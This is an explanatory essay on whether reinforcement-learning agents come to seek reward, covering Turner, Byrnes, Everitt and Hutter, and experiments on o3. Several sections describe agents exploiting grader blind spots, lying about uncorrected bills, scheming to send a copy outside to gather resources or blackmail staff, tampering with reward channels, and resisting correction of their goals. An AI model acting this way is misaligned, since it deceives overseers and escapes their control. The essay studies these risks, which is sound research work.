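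*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers a rule for choosing between them. All else equal, training is more likely to produce goals that correlate more consistently with reward. These could include convincing the supervisor, acquiring resources (which many tasks require) and maximizing the number that the supervisor records. For example, when a grader approves an email about a bill that nobody corrected, the reward is consistent with the goal "get the highest number" but not with "do what I was asked".

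In practice the advantage is smaller than this suggests. An agent with a hidden reward has to guess what will earn reward. If graders reward the instructed behavior 95% of the time, its guesses must be right more than 95% of the time to beat following instructions. Early in training, they may well not be that accurate. A capable agent that knows a lot about its graders could guess better than that, and broad training would then favor guessing.

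### Agents that already know about reward

In 2025 Turner withdrew his argument that thoughts about reward would come too late to matter. He had pictured a robot that learns about the world during training. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict a huge amount of text, some of it about reinforcement learning. They already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so they may think about reward while they work, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. Turner adds that the models have also learned a stereotype of clever AIs that pursue reward, and may come to act it out. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

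Training does seem to strengthen such thoughts. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports on the language model o3 during capabilities training, before any safety training. The model reasoned increasingly about scoring and oversight outside the task's scenario, on tests of both ability and alignment. In scenarios about falsifying logs, this reasoning became more common while total reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader.

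A model can think about reward without wanting it. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* comes closer to Turner's test. The model has to give an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that odd numbers earn reward. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from late in the capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early one. It did so even when it first had to decode the hint from an obscure programming language, and sometimes even when the prompt said emphatically that nobody wanted this behavior. It didn't follow the hint when the label "reward" was changed to "cost" or "loss".

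Because a model might take a hint like that for a trick, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed before the test began. They trained two copies of each o3 checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and in the other's, the reverse is true. They then gave both copies coding tasks that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

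When developers train language models this way, the score usually goes to the learning rule, not into the text the model reads. Hiding the reward in this sense evidently doesn't stop a model from caring how the grader judges its work.

Turner answers evidence of this kind by distinguishing pursuing the reward number for its own sake from finding unintended ways to produce work that scores well. He thinks language models have so far done almost entirely the latter. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step into tampering, and Claude modified its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Under the conditions he set in 2025, his prediction fails only if a model tries to influence the reward signal itself, and breaking a promise to finish some code doesn't meet that requirement.

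But his 2022 definition had no such condition, and under it, giving an odd number when the user wanted an even one looks like a small case of choosing reward without the task. One such choice doesn't make the model a reward optimizer, and the model may have taken the hint as a clue to what the user really wanted. Neither experiment shows whether the model wants reward as an end or as a means. Still, the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, which wouldn't be true of an agent that had come to value honesty and was protecting that value.

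### What would rule reward-seeking out

Turner thinks the order in which the agent learns things matters more than the choice of reward function. In his view, the agent has to care strongly about the task before it thinks much about reward or can reach the reward channel, so he would keep the button away from it early on.

He illustrates how this might happen with a story about training a robot to want diamonds. The designers give the robot a concept of diamonds, reward it for approaching them, and then swap in other objects and penalize it for approaching those. They do this early, while the robot knows nothing about training and so can't behave well just to avoid having its values changed. It ends up wanting diamonds, with only a minor desire for reward. Later in the story, it kills everyone and takes over the world to make more diamonds, so an agent that doesn't seek reward can still be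 extremely dangerous.

For the email agent, the equivalent would be to penalize convincing emails about uncorrected bills while the agent is still naive. This could teach it to care about the bill rather than the look of the email, but an agent that wanted only reward would respond to the penalty just as readily, so the penalty couldn't teach the agent to care about the bill rather than reward. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that training has nothing to penalize in a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader.

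The developers would therefore have to influence what the agent thinks about while it works. They could leave discussions of AI training out of the pretraining text and avoid mentioning scores in their instructions. This might only work for a while, since an agent that can manage a company's accounts will probably work out eventually that someone grades its emails. Turner hopes that by then it will care enough about the bills to refuse experiences that would make it stop caring.

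## The view that the agent comes to value looking good to the grader

Turner hopes that the agent will care about the bills before it understands how people grade its emails. Steven Byrnes doubts this. He agrees that the agent probably won't want reward for its own sake, and that a hidden reward channel gives it no button to want and no disapproving face to fear. But he thinks graders' mistakes are enough to teach the agent to value seeming to complete the task, and to mind only getting caught. He worked this out in *Self-dialogue*, in which an optimist and a pessimist argue until they reach a position that neither started with, and restated it more briefly in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (July 2025).

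### A reward that ignores motives

Nearly every reward function in the research literature is behaviorist in Byrnes's sense, meaning it depends only on outward behavior and the state of the world. For example, a game-playing agent gets points for winning. A language model gets a score from a program trained on examples of good and bad answers, whose only input is the text. Curiosity rewards, which some researchers give an agent for encountering something new to it, are an exception because they depend on what the agent already knows.

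Under a behaviorist reward function, the sentence "your bill is now right" earns the same reward whether the agent has checked or is guessing. The pessimist in *Self-dialogue* imagines an agent that at first says such things only when it believes them. Sooner or later it says one when it is only 95% sure, and earns just as much. Then it tries 90%. The value function gradually learns that reward depends on the statement rather than the belief behind it. The agent can hardly avoid these experiences the way a person can avoid a nicotine habit by never smoking, because its confidence will vary from one statement to the next.

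This doesn't yet make the agent dishonest. The accounts are part of the outside world, so an agent could be indifferent to its own motives and still want the bill to be right. The optimist argues roughly that if helpful actions reliably earn reward, the agent will want to do helpful things, and that is good enough. So to conclude that the agent becomes dishonest, Byrnes also has to assume that the graders are sometimes wrong about the outside world.

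He thinks this is unavoidable. The agent learns the rules partly by breaking them and losing reward, and no grader will catch every breach. Borderline breaches are especially hard to catch, such as a slightly flattering description or silence about a problem barely worth mentioning. "Follow the rules" therefore usually predicts reward, but "follow the rules unless you can get away with breaking them" always does.

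### Visible and concealed violations

Suppose the email agent sometimes tells a customer that it has corrected her bill when it hasn't. Skipping the correction saves time and earns the agent 1 more in reward than making it. If the graders catch the violation, they deduct 3. Half of these violations are visible because the old figure appears in a statement attached to the email, and the graders always catch them. The other half are concealed because the wrong figure appears only in the accounts, which the graders never open.

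| | Visible violation | Concealed violation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward, compared with honest work | −2 | +1 |
| Estimate with one concept, "violation" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prediction error with one concept | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Estimate with two concepts | −2 | +1 |
| Prediction error with two concepts | 0 | 0 |

An agent with the single concept avoids every violation because it expects −0.5 from a violation and 0 from honest work. But whenever it does commit a violation, its estimate is off by 1.5, and further learning about that one concept can't remove the error. Once the agent has a separate concept for each kind of violation, its estimates fit the rewards exactly. It then avoids visible violations and looks for chances to commit concealed ones.

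Byrnes expects the agent to make this split because its world model will become most detailed where the details affect reward. An agent that loses reward whenever it gets caught will learn a lot about what leads to getting caught. The two kinds of violation will eventually seem as different to it as tofu and feta seem to us.

Raising the penalty from 3 to 30 would lower the value of a visible violation to −29 but leave a concealed one at +1. Opening the accounts occasionally would help more. If the graders catch a fraction p of concealed violations, a concealed violation is worth 1 − 3p on average, which is negative when p is above one third. So the graders don't have to be perfect, and mistakes that the agent can't predict may do no harm. But they must catch more than a third of every kind of violation that the agent can recognize in advance. If they open the accounts only for large customers,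 the agent can learn to treat small customers differently.

It is less certain that the agent would ever discover the split. Once the average is negative, the agent has a reason to stop committing violations, and then it stops learning about them. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a similar case, in which a five-year-old steals cookies so clumsily that his parents catch him even when he expects to get away with it. The child settles on "never steal" and doesn't test the rule again when he is older and more skillful.

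Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, thinks this is the wrong explanation of honesty in children, who are born with many instincts for dealing with cheats. He compares them to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but the animal already has the complex biology needed to grow the coat, and a species without it would just be cold. He allows that a learner could get stuck on a simple rule in matters where it has no such instincts.

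An artificial agent might be in that position, so Alexander's suggestion could apply to it better than to children. But the graders would have to catch everything while the agent was still clumsy. The pessimist answers that they would have to catch even flattery and convenient wording, which a fairly weak agent can already get away with.

### Three attitudes to human feedback

At the start of *Self-dialogue*, the pessimist expects the agent to care explicitly about human feedback, while the optimist expects it not to care, or to care so little that other motives determine its behavior. By the end, both think the best realistic outcome is an agent that cares implicitly. Such an agent dislikes the kinds of cheating that an outsider could see. It need not think about graders, but it dislikes almost exactly what they penalize.

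We could tell the three attitudes apart by letting the agent learn that the graders will open the accounts from tomorrow.

| Attitude to feedback | How the agent regards an uncorrected bill | What it does on hearing the news |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cares explicitly | It asks itself whether the grader will notice | Starts correcting the accounts at once |
| Cares implicitly | A wrong figure in the attached statement seems bad, and one in the accounts seems fine | Carries on until penalties change its estimates |
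| Doesn't care | A wrong figure seems bad anywhere | Carries on correcting bills, as it always has |

When people get caught, they usually see someone notice and scowl before anything worse happens, so they learn to dread the scowl. Because its reward channel is hidden, the email agent never sees such a reaction. The pessimist admits that this difference misled him into feeling sure the agent would think about getting caught. Byrnes concludes that the agent could come to care explicitly about getting caught, but that this is avoidable.

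He considers it implausible that the agent would not care which kind of violation it commits, and the table of violations illustrates why. An agent that disliked both kinds equally would keep mispredicting its reward, and each error would push its values towards the distinction the graders are in effect making. This reasoning is sound if the agent keeps committing both kinds and can tell them apart.

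Implicit caring may also become explicit. An agent might notice what all the violations it likes have in common, just as someone who enjoys twenty dishes with cashews will probably notice the cashews.

### Why this could lead to scheming

Byrnes uses "scheming" to mean pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for a chance to escape control or do something drastic, whether or not the agent ever finds one.

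Byrnes's argument in the July post doesn't require the agent to want reward. An agent that sincerely wants to write a great scientific paper could write a better one with more computing power, money and hired help. A copy of the agent, loose on the internet, could acquire all of these by whatever means worked and send them back. Byrnes calls the copy a "friend on the outside". It would be just as useful to an agent that wants to win video games, and an agent that wants to wirehead could have it blackmail the laboratory's staff.

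An agent that disliked theft and deception would have a reason to reject this plan even if it would work well. But if the graders have taught the agent to dislike only the theft and deception that people catch, it has no objection to a plan that nobody will detect. If the operators ask whether it would ever carry out such a plan, it will say no, because they would see an admission.

Byrnes concedes that this isn't airtight, since training often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. There is also some tension within the argument. To like concealed violations, the agent must draw a fine distinction between what graders catch and what they miss. To get from an uncorrected bill to a copy of itself seizing power abroad, it must ignore a far larger distinction, between petty and catastrophic violations. Training has given it no experience of the catastrophic kind, so its attitude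 to them depends on how its values extrapolate. Byrnes compares it to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and sincerely wants to go to outer space. Desires do sometimes grow like this, but plenty of people who pad their expenses have no wish to rob a bank. (Byrnes could reply that human social instincts hold them back, and that the agent would have none.)

He also describes a gradual route from flattery to manipulation to mind control. *Self-dialogue* discusses an example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, which suggests that this route may have a gap. A cleaner breaks a valuable vase. The owner would most like the cleaner to admit it, would be less pleased if the cleaner swept up the pieces and kept quiet, and would be even less pleased by a feeble attempt to hide the evidence. But if the cleaner buys an identical vase and lies thoroughly, the owner notices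 nothing and gives the best rating of all. An agent that starts from the honest answer and improves by small steps would have to pass through the bad ratings in between to reach the elaborate lie.

Byrnes replies that small concealments often succeed. Whether they do probably depends on the job, since a wrong entry in accounts that nobody opens is much harder to notice than a missing vase. The difficulty of progressing from feeble lies to elaborate ones also offers less protection against an agent that plans, because it can think of an elaborate lie without practicing feeble ones first. After criticism from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, Byrnes gave the gradual route less emphasis and accepted that it doesn't settle the question.

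### Could better training prevent it?

Most of the July post consists of eight optimistic counterarguments and Byrnes's answers. One proposal uses honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave that the operators set up and watch. If the operators penalize the agent each time it takes one of these opportunities, perhaps it will stop wanting to misbehave.

Byrnes answers with the example of a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus is about to leave for a country that won't send him back. He will obviously get on the bus. The punishments taught him which escapes fail, but he wants to be free as much as ever. Likewise, a penalty for taking the bait would teach the agent that this violation was a visible one, and concealed violations would stay at +1. Byrnes still recommends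 honeypots as a check on the agent, but not as a way to give it good values.

The prisoner example is convincing only about someone who already wants to escape, since the prisoner wanted freedom before anyone punished him. The dispute is about whether the agent would acquire the unwanted desire in the first place. To argue that it would, Byrnes has to rely on the smaller violations that earned reward earlier.

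The agent can learn an exception to "follow the rules" even if training favors simpler rules. Byrnes points out that MuZero's value function can learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. Simplicity might decide which rule the agent learns if the agent had no evidence either way, but it has already been rewarded for concealed violations.

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025), Byrnes adds that "don't mislead people" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require a model of what someone else believes. He is fairly sure that the agent would learn the bad rule first, because it is closely connected to the other person's annoyance. That reason doesn't apply to the emails, where the agent doesn't see anyone get annoyed.

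Simplicity might also matter more when concealed violations are rare. In the example, the mean squared error from using one concept is 2.25. If only one violation in a hundred were concealed, the error would be about 0.09. The agent would then gain much less from splitting the concept, though a capable agent that kept learning might eventually find the split.

Christiano suggested using a reward function that gets smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes takes this to mean something like having AI assistants help the graders, and objects that the assistants would still miss things. Shah replied in the comments that the assistants only need to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, and complained that Byrnes assumed a flawless adversary and flawed helpers. Byrnes answered that he claimed only that the agent would love to escape if it were sure of getting away with it,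 not that it would ever be sure.

Shah's condition seems to affect the agent's desires as well as its opportunities. If the graders catch more than a third of every kind of violation that the agent can recognize, no kind has a positive value, and nothing teaches the agent that concealment increases its reward. In the example, only predictable gaps in the grading teach the agent this, though Byrnes writes as if any undetected violation would. But human graders do have predictable gaps, and a capable agent would be good at finding them.

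Another commenter proposed that the reward function should track its uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its estimate. This resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimism, applied to the grading instead of the agent's plans. It would help with strange outputs that no grader had seen before, but it would do little about the uncorrected bill, because the email looks ordinary and wouldn't make the grader uncertain.

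Farquhar, Lindner and Shah propose a different method in *MONA*. It rewards each step according to whether an overseer, looking ahead, approves of it, and doesn't let later results add to the reward for earlier steps. The agent then gets no reward today for a scheme that would succeed next month unless the scheme already looks good to the overseer. Byrnes rejects this method mainly because he thinks the resulting agent wouldn't be capable enough. If he is wrong, developers could keep a behaviorist reward function and avoid much of the danger.

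Shah thinks even ordinary training gives some of this protection, because it rewards only what pays off within a limited time. Byrnes doesn't expect the protection to hold for an agent that plans, since such an agent can value outcomes much further off than any it has experienced. He gives the example of his ten-year-old, who has a thirty-year career plan.

Byrnes thinks current language models are a poor guide to how the agent he is worried about would behave. This is his answer to the most obvious counterargument, that companies already train language models on human ratings and these models don't try to launch coups. *Foom & Doom 2* attributes almost all of a language model's competent behavior to its having learned what people would write, whereas the agent would act as it does because of its past and present rewards. Byrnes expected language models to become more like that agent as developers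 relied more on reinforcement learning, and he noted in July 2025 that models trained on tasks with checkable answers often lied and cheated. But he didn't count the lies of OpenAI's o3 as an example of his problem, because they were so obvious that developers would know how to train them away.

Højmark and colleagues' later experiment comes closer to supporting this view. In it, o3's honesty depended on what it believed about the grader, which looks like explicit caring about feedback. But o3 already knew about graders from pretraining, so the experiment is weaker evidence about an agent that learns its values from reward alone.

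### Reward functions that read thoughts

Byrnes thinks the solution is a reward that depends partly on what the agent is thinking, and he cites human kindness as evidence that this can work. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a small treat for his wife if he presses a button that destroys a planet of happy aliens, so far away that nobody could ever find out. He wouldn't press it, and he thinks this is because the thought of their suffering triggers a negative reward in his brain, as real as the one from stubbing a toe. The email agent gets no such negative reward for an undetected violation.

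Giving a brain a reward like this isn't straightforward, because genes can't specify in advance what the thought of a suffering alien looks like. Byrnes's December 2025 essay *Reward Function Design* explains his hypothesis with spiders. Evolution can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for the belief that a spider is somewhere nearby. If only the value function generalized from the sight to the belief, that generalization would fade, and people would learn that closing their eyes solves the problem. Byrnes proposes that the brain also has a learned predictor that feeds into the reward, so that merely thinking of the unseen spider lowers the reward itself.

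He thinks compassion works in a similar way. A predictor learns to recognize other people while they are physically present. When nobody is there, it stops learning but still responds to thoughts about people, which is why most of us don't gradually learn to cheat our friends whenever they are out of the room. Pride also helps, since people get a small reward from imagining how those they admire would see them. They get this reward while they are behaving well, so it gives them no direct reason to scheme for it later.

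Suppose a detector subtracted 2 from the email agent's reward whenever the agent knew it was leaving a bill wrong. A visible violation would then be worth −4 and a concealed one −1, so being able to tell them apart would no longer give the agent a reason to commit either.

One commenter on the July post asked whether Byrnes's argument applies equally to any imperfect reward function, including one that reads thoughts, since the agent could learn to fake the inner signs of sincerity. In the example, a violation that escaped both the graders and the detector would be worth +1 again, and the agent might find such violations by learning to think of an uncorrected bill as a correction it had postponed. Byrnes partly agreed. He already accepted that some rewards of this type don't help, because curiosity makes the problem worse. Stopping the detector's learning when nobody is present would keep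 it from forgetting what it had learned, but wouldn't prevent the agent from finding thoughts the detector fails to recognize.

Others doubted that human instincts are a good model. One reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* observed that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even when they could see the suffering. Another guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button. Byrnes answered that if even some people are kind when nobody is watching, such a reward function can exist.

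Even so, engineers might not be able to copy it. Alexander asked why researchers couldn't study how evolution produced human morality and give an AI the same design. Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't work with anything like current training methods, which differ too much from the process that produced human brains. Byrnes is more hopeful, partly because he expects a different kind of AI, whose programmers would write the reward function themselves. He thinks any safe agent of this kind would need rewards that depend on its thoughts, but that such rewards wouldn't be enough to make it safe. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* he admits that nobody has a good solution yet, and that his account of human social instincts still needs experimental evidence, including maps of the brain's wiring.

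## The view that it depends on what the planner is built to maximize

Turner and Byrnes try to predict what training will make an agent value, whereas Tom Everitt, Marcus Hutter and their collaborators ask what the designers have programmed the planner to maximize. In their analysis, "model-based agent" covers several designs, and only some of them would seize their own reward channel.

### Two objectives

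Suppose an agent at time k is comparing plans that run until time m. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the settings of the reward function at that time. The settings can change because the reward function is a computer program that the operators or the agent might edit. The reward at time t is R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

A standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected total of the rewards it will actually observe:

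Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), for t from k+1 to m

Another design imagines the same futures but scores all of them with the settings in force at the moment of choosing:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), for t from k+1 to m

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls the second design current-reward-function optimization. The paper traces the design to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code.

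The formulas differ by one subscript. Under the first, the agent can raise a plan's score by including a step that changes the settings. Under the second, this doesn't help, because the agent scores future states using only the current settings.

### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. At each step its reward is

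Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the program starts with the settings reversed, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Two squares of the grid are switches, and each flips one setting between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. Another square represents the user, who corrects both settings if the agent passes.

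The grid contains one diamond and two rocks. If the goal area has room for all three, each plan earns the following at every step after the agent completes it.

| Plan | Scored with the settings at that time | Scored with the present settings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push in both rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Flip the diamond switch, then push in everything | 3 | 1 |
| Let the user correct the settings, then push in the diamond | 1 | −1 |

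The standard agent evaluates plans using the middle column. Given enough time, it flips the switch and collects everything. The agent that uses its present reward function relies on the last column, where a diamond in the goal area lowers a plan's value, so it leaves the switches alone and pushes in the rocks.

Neither agent does what the designers wanted. Current-reward-function optimization removes the motive for rewriting the reward function but does not make that function a good one, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the email agent's planner used a fixed function that rated how convincing an email was, the agent would never tamper with that function, but it would still write convincing emails about uncorrected bills.

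### Whether the agent accepts correction

In the grid, the user's square lies on the direct route from the agent's starting point to the rocks. An agent that scores possible futures using its current settings might cross that square or walk around it, depending on what it expects its later self to do.

If the agent foresees that it will push in the diamond instead of the rocks once corrected, it walks around the user, because under its current settings that future is worth −1 per step, compared with 2 for gathering rocks. This is goal preservation, which in this case keeps a mistake from being corrected.

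Another agent plans as if its present aims would never change. It predicts that after crossing the user's square it will push in the rocks as before, for the same 2 per step. A detour would only waste time, so it takes the direct route. The user then corrects the settings, and from then on the agent gathers the diamond. It is the only one of these agents that does the intended task, and it does so because it wrongly assumed that its aims would stay the same.

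An agent of this second kind also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues therefore think the choice depends on whether designers care more about preventing accidental changes or about being able to make deliberate ones. If the agent learns its values, designers may make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning rule. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, naturally take later changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes the best available next action, may naturally ignore them.

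Their results also depend on assumptions that could fail in practice. For instance, the settings must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people or programs can read the settings, the agent might change them to convince others that it will cooperate.

### Agents that can replace their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, had already proved similar results in a more general setting. Their agents can replace their own utility function, which scores what happens from 0 to 1. The agents differ in how they evaluate such a replacement.

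| Agent | Utility function it uses to score the future | What it assumes about its later actions | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either assumption gives the same result | Installs a function that always returns 1 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | It will follow its present policy | May modify itself or not, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | Its present one | It will follow whatever policy it has then | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present function |

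The hedonistic agent gets the highest possible total by installing the constant function, whatever else happens in the world. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its scores. The ignorant agent might damage itself by accident.

The realistic agent can predict that a later self with a constant utility function would have no reason to do anything useful. In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function by typing a command. A realistic agent doesn't use the bug, because its later self would play worse chess. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion by proving that an agent could be optimal without modifying itself. The 2016 theorem is stronger because it covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties arbitrarily.

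So a capable agent protects its goals only if it foresees what a change to them would do and judges the result by its present goals. As in the grid, the drawback is that a realistic agent resists correction of a mistaken utility function. It may even turn itself into an agent that no longer learns or explores.

The theorem is less reassuring about reward than it first appears, because it doesn't restrict what the agent's current utility function can be about. In ordinary reinforcement learning, utility is the latest reward received, and the chess agent starts with this function. If the agent is realistic, it will refuse to replace the function, so it will keep seeking reward. Nothing in the theorem stops it from doing so by altering the chess program to report a win after every move, as Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote.

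The rocks-and-diamonds agent avoids this only because its reward function counts rocks and diamonds. But if the function counts diamonds through a camera, as in another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens and raise its reward without changing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues discuss Hibbard's remedy, which is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the raw image. An agent that knows it has taped up a picture doesn't believe there is a diamond behind it. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly, which is hard when they are the internal state of a neural network.

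### Reward as evidence

All these designs require someone to write down a function of the state of the world. Nobody knows how to do that for most real jobs, and reward is attractive partly because a person can give a high score to good work instead. Everitt and Hutter (2016) try to keep this convenience in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* by having the agent treat reward as evidence about a true utility function that it doesn't know.

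Their agent has two sets of beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that it will observe reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that state s is truly worth r. Suppose the email agent thinks that correcting a bill has an 80% chance of earning a reward of 1 and otherwise earns 0. It also thinks there is an 80% chance that a corrected bill is truly worth 1. It is certain that it would observe a reward of 1 if it entered its own score, but it thinks the resulting state has only a 10% chance of truly being worth 1.

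The simplest version of such an agent does not reject tampering. When it simulates observing the 1, it updates on that number as if no tampering had occurred. This leaves only the utility functions that assign 1 to the tampered situation, so the agent values tampering at 1 and honest work at 0.8. Everitt and Hutter prove that without some further restriction, such an agent values every action exactly as a standard reward-maximizer would.

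The restriction they add is that the agent may consider only actions after which B and C agree. Correcting the bill passes, because both probabilities are 80%. Entering the score fails, because they are 100% and 10%. The value of each permitted action a then reduces to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) C(u) u(s), summed over states s and possible utility functions u

B(s | a) is the chance that the action leads to state s, and C(u) is the agent's current confidence in u. The reward no longer appears in the formula. The agent can still learn from rewards it receives, but it can't expect any action to shift its beliefs in a direction it chooses. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. You learn there is milk when you see it, not when you decide to look, and holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes is cheating. The designers don't have to list the actions that count as cheating.

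The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and Everitt and Hutter leave open how to choose the initial beliefs robustly. The proof also assumes that rewards are honest unless the agent interferes with them. The graders in the email example break this assumption. If they regularly approve convincing emails about uncorrected bills, the agent will treat such emails as truly good, and B and C will agree about them. The method also requires the agent to observe its reward, so it could work if the email agent reads its score when the operators unpause it, but not if the training code keeps the score out of its observations.

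The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes a similar account of people and animals. In the standard theory, reward is both a simple signal that updates the agent's estimates and what the agent is ultimately trying to get. De Font-Reaulx doubts that anything in us is both. If reward is an innate signal set off by things like food and injury, science and love are only ways of getting more of the signal, and the best life would be spent pressing a button that produces it. If reward is instead the achievement of goals we have acquired, such as our children's happiness, it can't explain how we learned to have them.

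He separates the jobs by treating the signal as evidence about a further quantity, which he calls basic value, much as the signal from the retina is evidence about distance. A rational agent of this kind wouldn't wirehead, because it would only be misleading itself. It can also revise its estimates of basic value without any new signal, as when someone who wants a donut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

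De Font-Reaulx shows that TD learning can find the right values if the signal is correct on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if healthy eating has basic value but the signal responds to sugar. But the update is the same calculation whether we regard the reward as evidence of value or as the target. If a TD learner manufactures a reward of 1 and updates on it, its estimate of the value of doing so will rise, unless some other part of the agent discounts the manufactured reward. De Font-Reaulx's rational agent has such a part, but the designers of an artificial agent would have to build it or hope that training produces it.

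### What existing planners consult

Real planning systems don't fit either of the two original designs exactly, because they mostly score imagined futures with something they have learned. AlphaZero comes closest to having a reward function it can query. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained its network to estimate the expected result of a game, counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The search uses these estimates for unfinished positions and the result given by the rules for finished games. Its simulator contains only board positions, so its search can't include a plan to seize its reward channel.

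MuZero has no rulebook to consult. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves. After imagining n steps, it scores the line of play by

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

where each r is a predicted reward and v is the estimated value of the situation at the end. Every r and v in the formula comes from the network. Even when the search runs past the end of a chess game, MuZero goes on using its own estimates. The real reward enters only during training, as the target for the predictions.

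Dreamer, another family of agents from Google DeepMind, uses imagined futures to train a policy instead of searching through them before each move. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual target for this training:

Vₜ = r̂ₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) v(zₜ₊₁) + λVₜ₊₁ ]

Here r̂ₜ is the predicted reward, v(zₜ₊₁) is the estimated value of the next imagined state, and λ sets how much the target relies on the rest of the imagined future instead of on that estimate. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, used a target of this form for Dreamer 4, which learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft entirely from recorded play. They first trained a world model on the recordings, then trained a reward predictor, and finally improved the policy inside the world model with the reward predictor held fixed.

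Dreamer 4 therefore resembles current-reward-function optimization, with a learned predictor in place of Θₖ. Events in an imagined future cannot change the predictor that scores that future. But the predictor is trained to estimate the reward that would actually arrive, which is the quantity in the standard agent's formula.

### How a learned predictor scores a new kind of plan

This ambiguity matters only when the email agent's planner considers an action unlike those in its past experience, such as writing a 1 into the memory cell that holds its score and ignoring the customer.

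The same code could produce a predictor that learns to estimate reward from the bill and the email, or one that learns to estimate the number in the cell. The first gives this plan 0, and the agent behaves as if it had a fixed reward function about bills. The second gives it 1, and the agent flips the switch, as the standard agent does.

This resembles Cohen's argument about two models of reward, except that Cohen's agent holds both models as hypotheses and has a reason to test them. Here the predictor has already generalized one way or the other, and the planner follows its predictions.

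Bengio and colleagues expect a capable agent to predict high reward from tampering. They add that a trained agent keeps pursuing the reward it anticipates even if no reward ever arrives after deployment, so switching off the reward channel then wouldn't remove the motive. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes predicts only that the value function and the real reward will diverge in unfamiliar situations, which could lead the agent to overlook tampering as easily as to tamper.

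There is some evidence about how learned models perform in situations unlike their training data, but none of it concerns tampering. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model can't generally evaluate policies accurately, and that its errors are worse for policies further from the one that collected its training data. The learned policy partly compensates by steering the search towards areas where the model is more accurate.

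The steering can be strong. With the constants that Schrittwieser and colleagues published, an untried action gets a bonus of about 36 times its prior probability by the end of 800 simulations. If a familiar action keeps a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search never tries an action with a prior probability below about 2%. (This ignores the random noise added in training.) An agent like MuZero might therefore leave its reward channel alone because it never considers tampering with it. An agent that can reason about its own computer would probably be better at thinking of unusual plans, so this protection may not last as agents improve.

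A learned predictor, unlike a fixed reward function, also changes with experience. If the email agent writes the 1 and the reward arrives, the learning rule will raise the predictor's estimate of the reward for doing so again. An agent that keeps learning can therefore start out like the one with a fixed function about bills and become a standard reward-maximizer after writing the 1 by accident just once and getting the reward.

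### Planning, and the place of the reward process

In March 2026, in the comments on *Physics of RL*, a post about when training produces reward-seeking, Byrnes proposed a way to sort these cases. The post had contrasted taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and optimizing for that. Byrnes objected that this contrast conflates whether the agent plans ahead with whether it treats the reward process as a part of the world to be optimized or acts as if that process were fixed and outside its reach.

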